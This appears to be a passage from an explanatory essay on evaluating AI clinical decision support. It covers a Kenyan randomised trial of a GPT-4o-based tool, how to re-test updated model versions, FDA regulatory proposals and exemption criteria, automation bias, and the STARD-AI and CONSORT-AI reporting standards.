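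Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested patient outcomes on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

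Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 310 and 723. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its interval includes both a useful benefit and a slight harm.

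The trial was also too small to detect the effect the tool was likely to have. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few improvements to a consultation could halve the failure rate. By the usual formula, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take over 100,000 patients.

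The clinicians' records did improve. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this secondary result in its headline. But the panel judged what clinicians had written down, so more complete notes could have earned better ratings even where the care was the same.

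The panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. It considered 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Much of the tool's possible benefit may therefore have been lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow its advice, a problem that testing the model alone could not have detected.

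### Whether every version needs its own trial

Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. By the time the journal accepted their paper in June 2026, OpenAI had newer models, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark". If every version had to pass a randomised trial before doctors could use it, patients would only ever have software that was a year or more out of date.

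There is still a serious case for such a rule. Nobody can infer from a version number how a model will behave, and better scores on a surrogate can accompany worse outcomes, as CAST showed with extra heartbeats. Doctors might also accept a more fluent model's mistakes more often.

But a trial also tests when the software interrupts, what it displays and how clinicians respond, and most of that stays the same after an update. A more sensible rule would require a trial for each new use and repeat the cheaper checks for every version. Suppose the old and new versions diagnose the same recorded cases, and exactly one version is right in 10% of cases. About 700 cases would be enough to show, with 80% power, that the new version is at most 3 percentage points less accurate. The evaluator would also rerun the tests of calibration, order and single findings. The software would need a new trial if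 it took over decisions from doctors, was used on a different kind of patient, or failed one of the checks.

This rule's weakness is that it assumes the checks predict patient outcomes, which the Kenyan trial did not prove. Hospitals could strengthen the rule by giving each update to randomly chosen clinicians first and recording their patients' outcomes, so that evidence builds up across versions.

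The FDA is considering something similar. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency proposes a "competency assessment" that combines benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, and would demand more of devices that act more independently or affect more serious decisions. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the underlying model after approval. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA comparing its approach to the way human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes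 as offering competing advice.

### Showing the basis of a recommendation

Existing American rules mostly address whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning. The law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

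To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and validated it, and on what data. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and identify anything missing or unexpected. In one example from the guidance, a program that ranks treatments for depression doesn't meet the condition because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

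An explicit calculation can meet these recommendations fairly easily. For the illustrative patient, it would show the 20% starting probability and its source, the D-dimer's likelihood ratio and the study behind it, and that there was no scan. A language model can write an equally clear explanation, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition for the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects urgency to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It cites only one paper for this, on automation bias in time-critical decision support, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The trial in Pakistan is better evidence that doctors over-rely on software, but it didn't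 test whether urgency makes this worse.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the year's changes to the guidance incremental. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device, and so is software that reads CT scans. A program that lists pulmonary embolism first for a breathless patient in an emergency department could fall into either category. Software that advises patients directly is a device, although other FDA policies may relax the requirements.

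Because the exemption depends on what the doctor can review, a program can qualify for it and still be badly calibrated. The FDA doesn't check the accuracy of exempt software before doctors use it, so hospitals have to look for evidence of it themselves.

STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, extends STARD, the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, with 18 new or modified items for artificial intelligence. The items cover where researchers got their data and how they used it, which system they tested and how they evaluated it, and what they did about bias and fairness. A hospital can ask a vendor for a report that follows the checklist and see whether the patients studied resemble its own. Trials have a separate standard, CONSORT-AI, which Agweyu and colleagues followed. Both are standards for reporting, so a study can satisfy STARD-AI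 even if it compared severe cases with healthy volunteers. The hospital still needs a QUADAS-style review to decide how far to trust the results.
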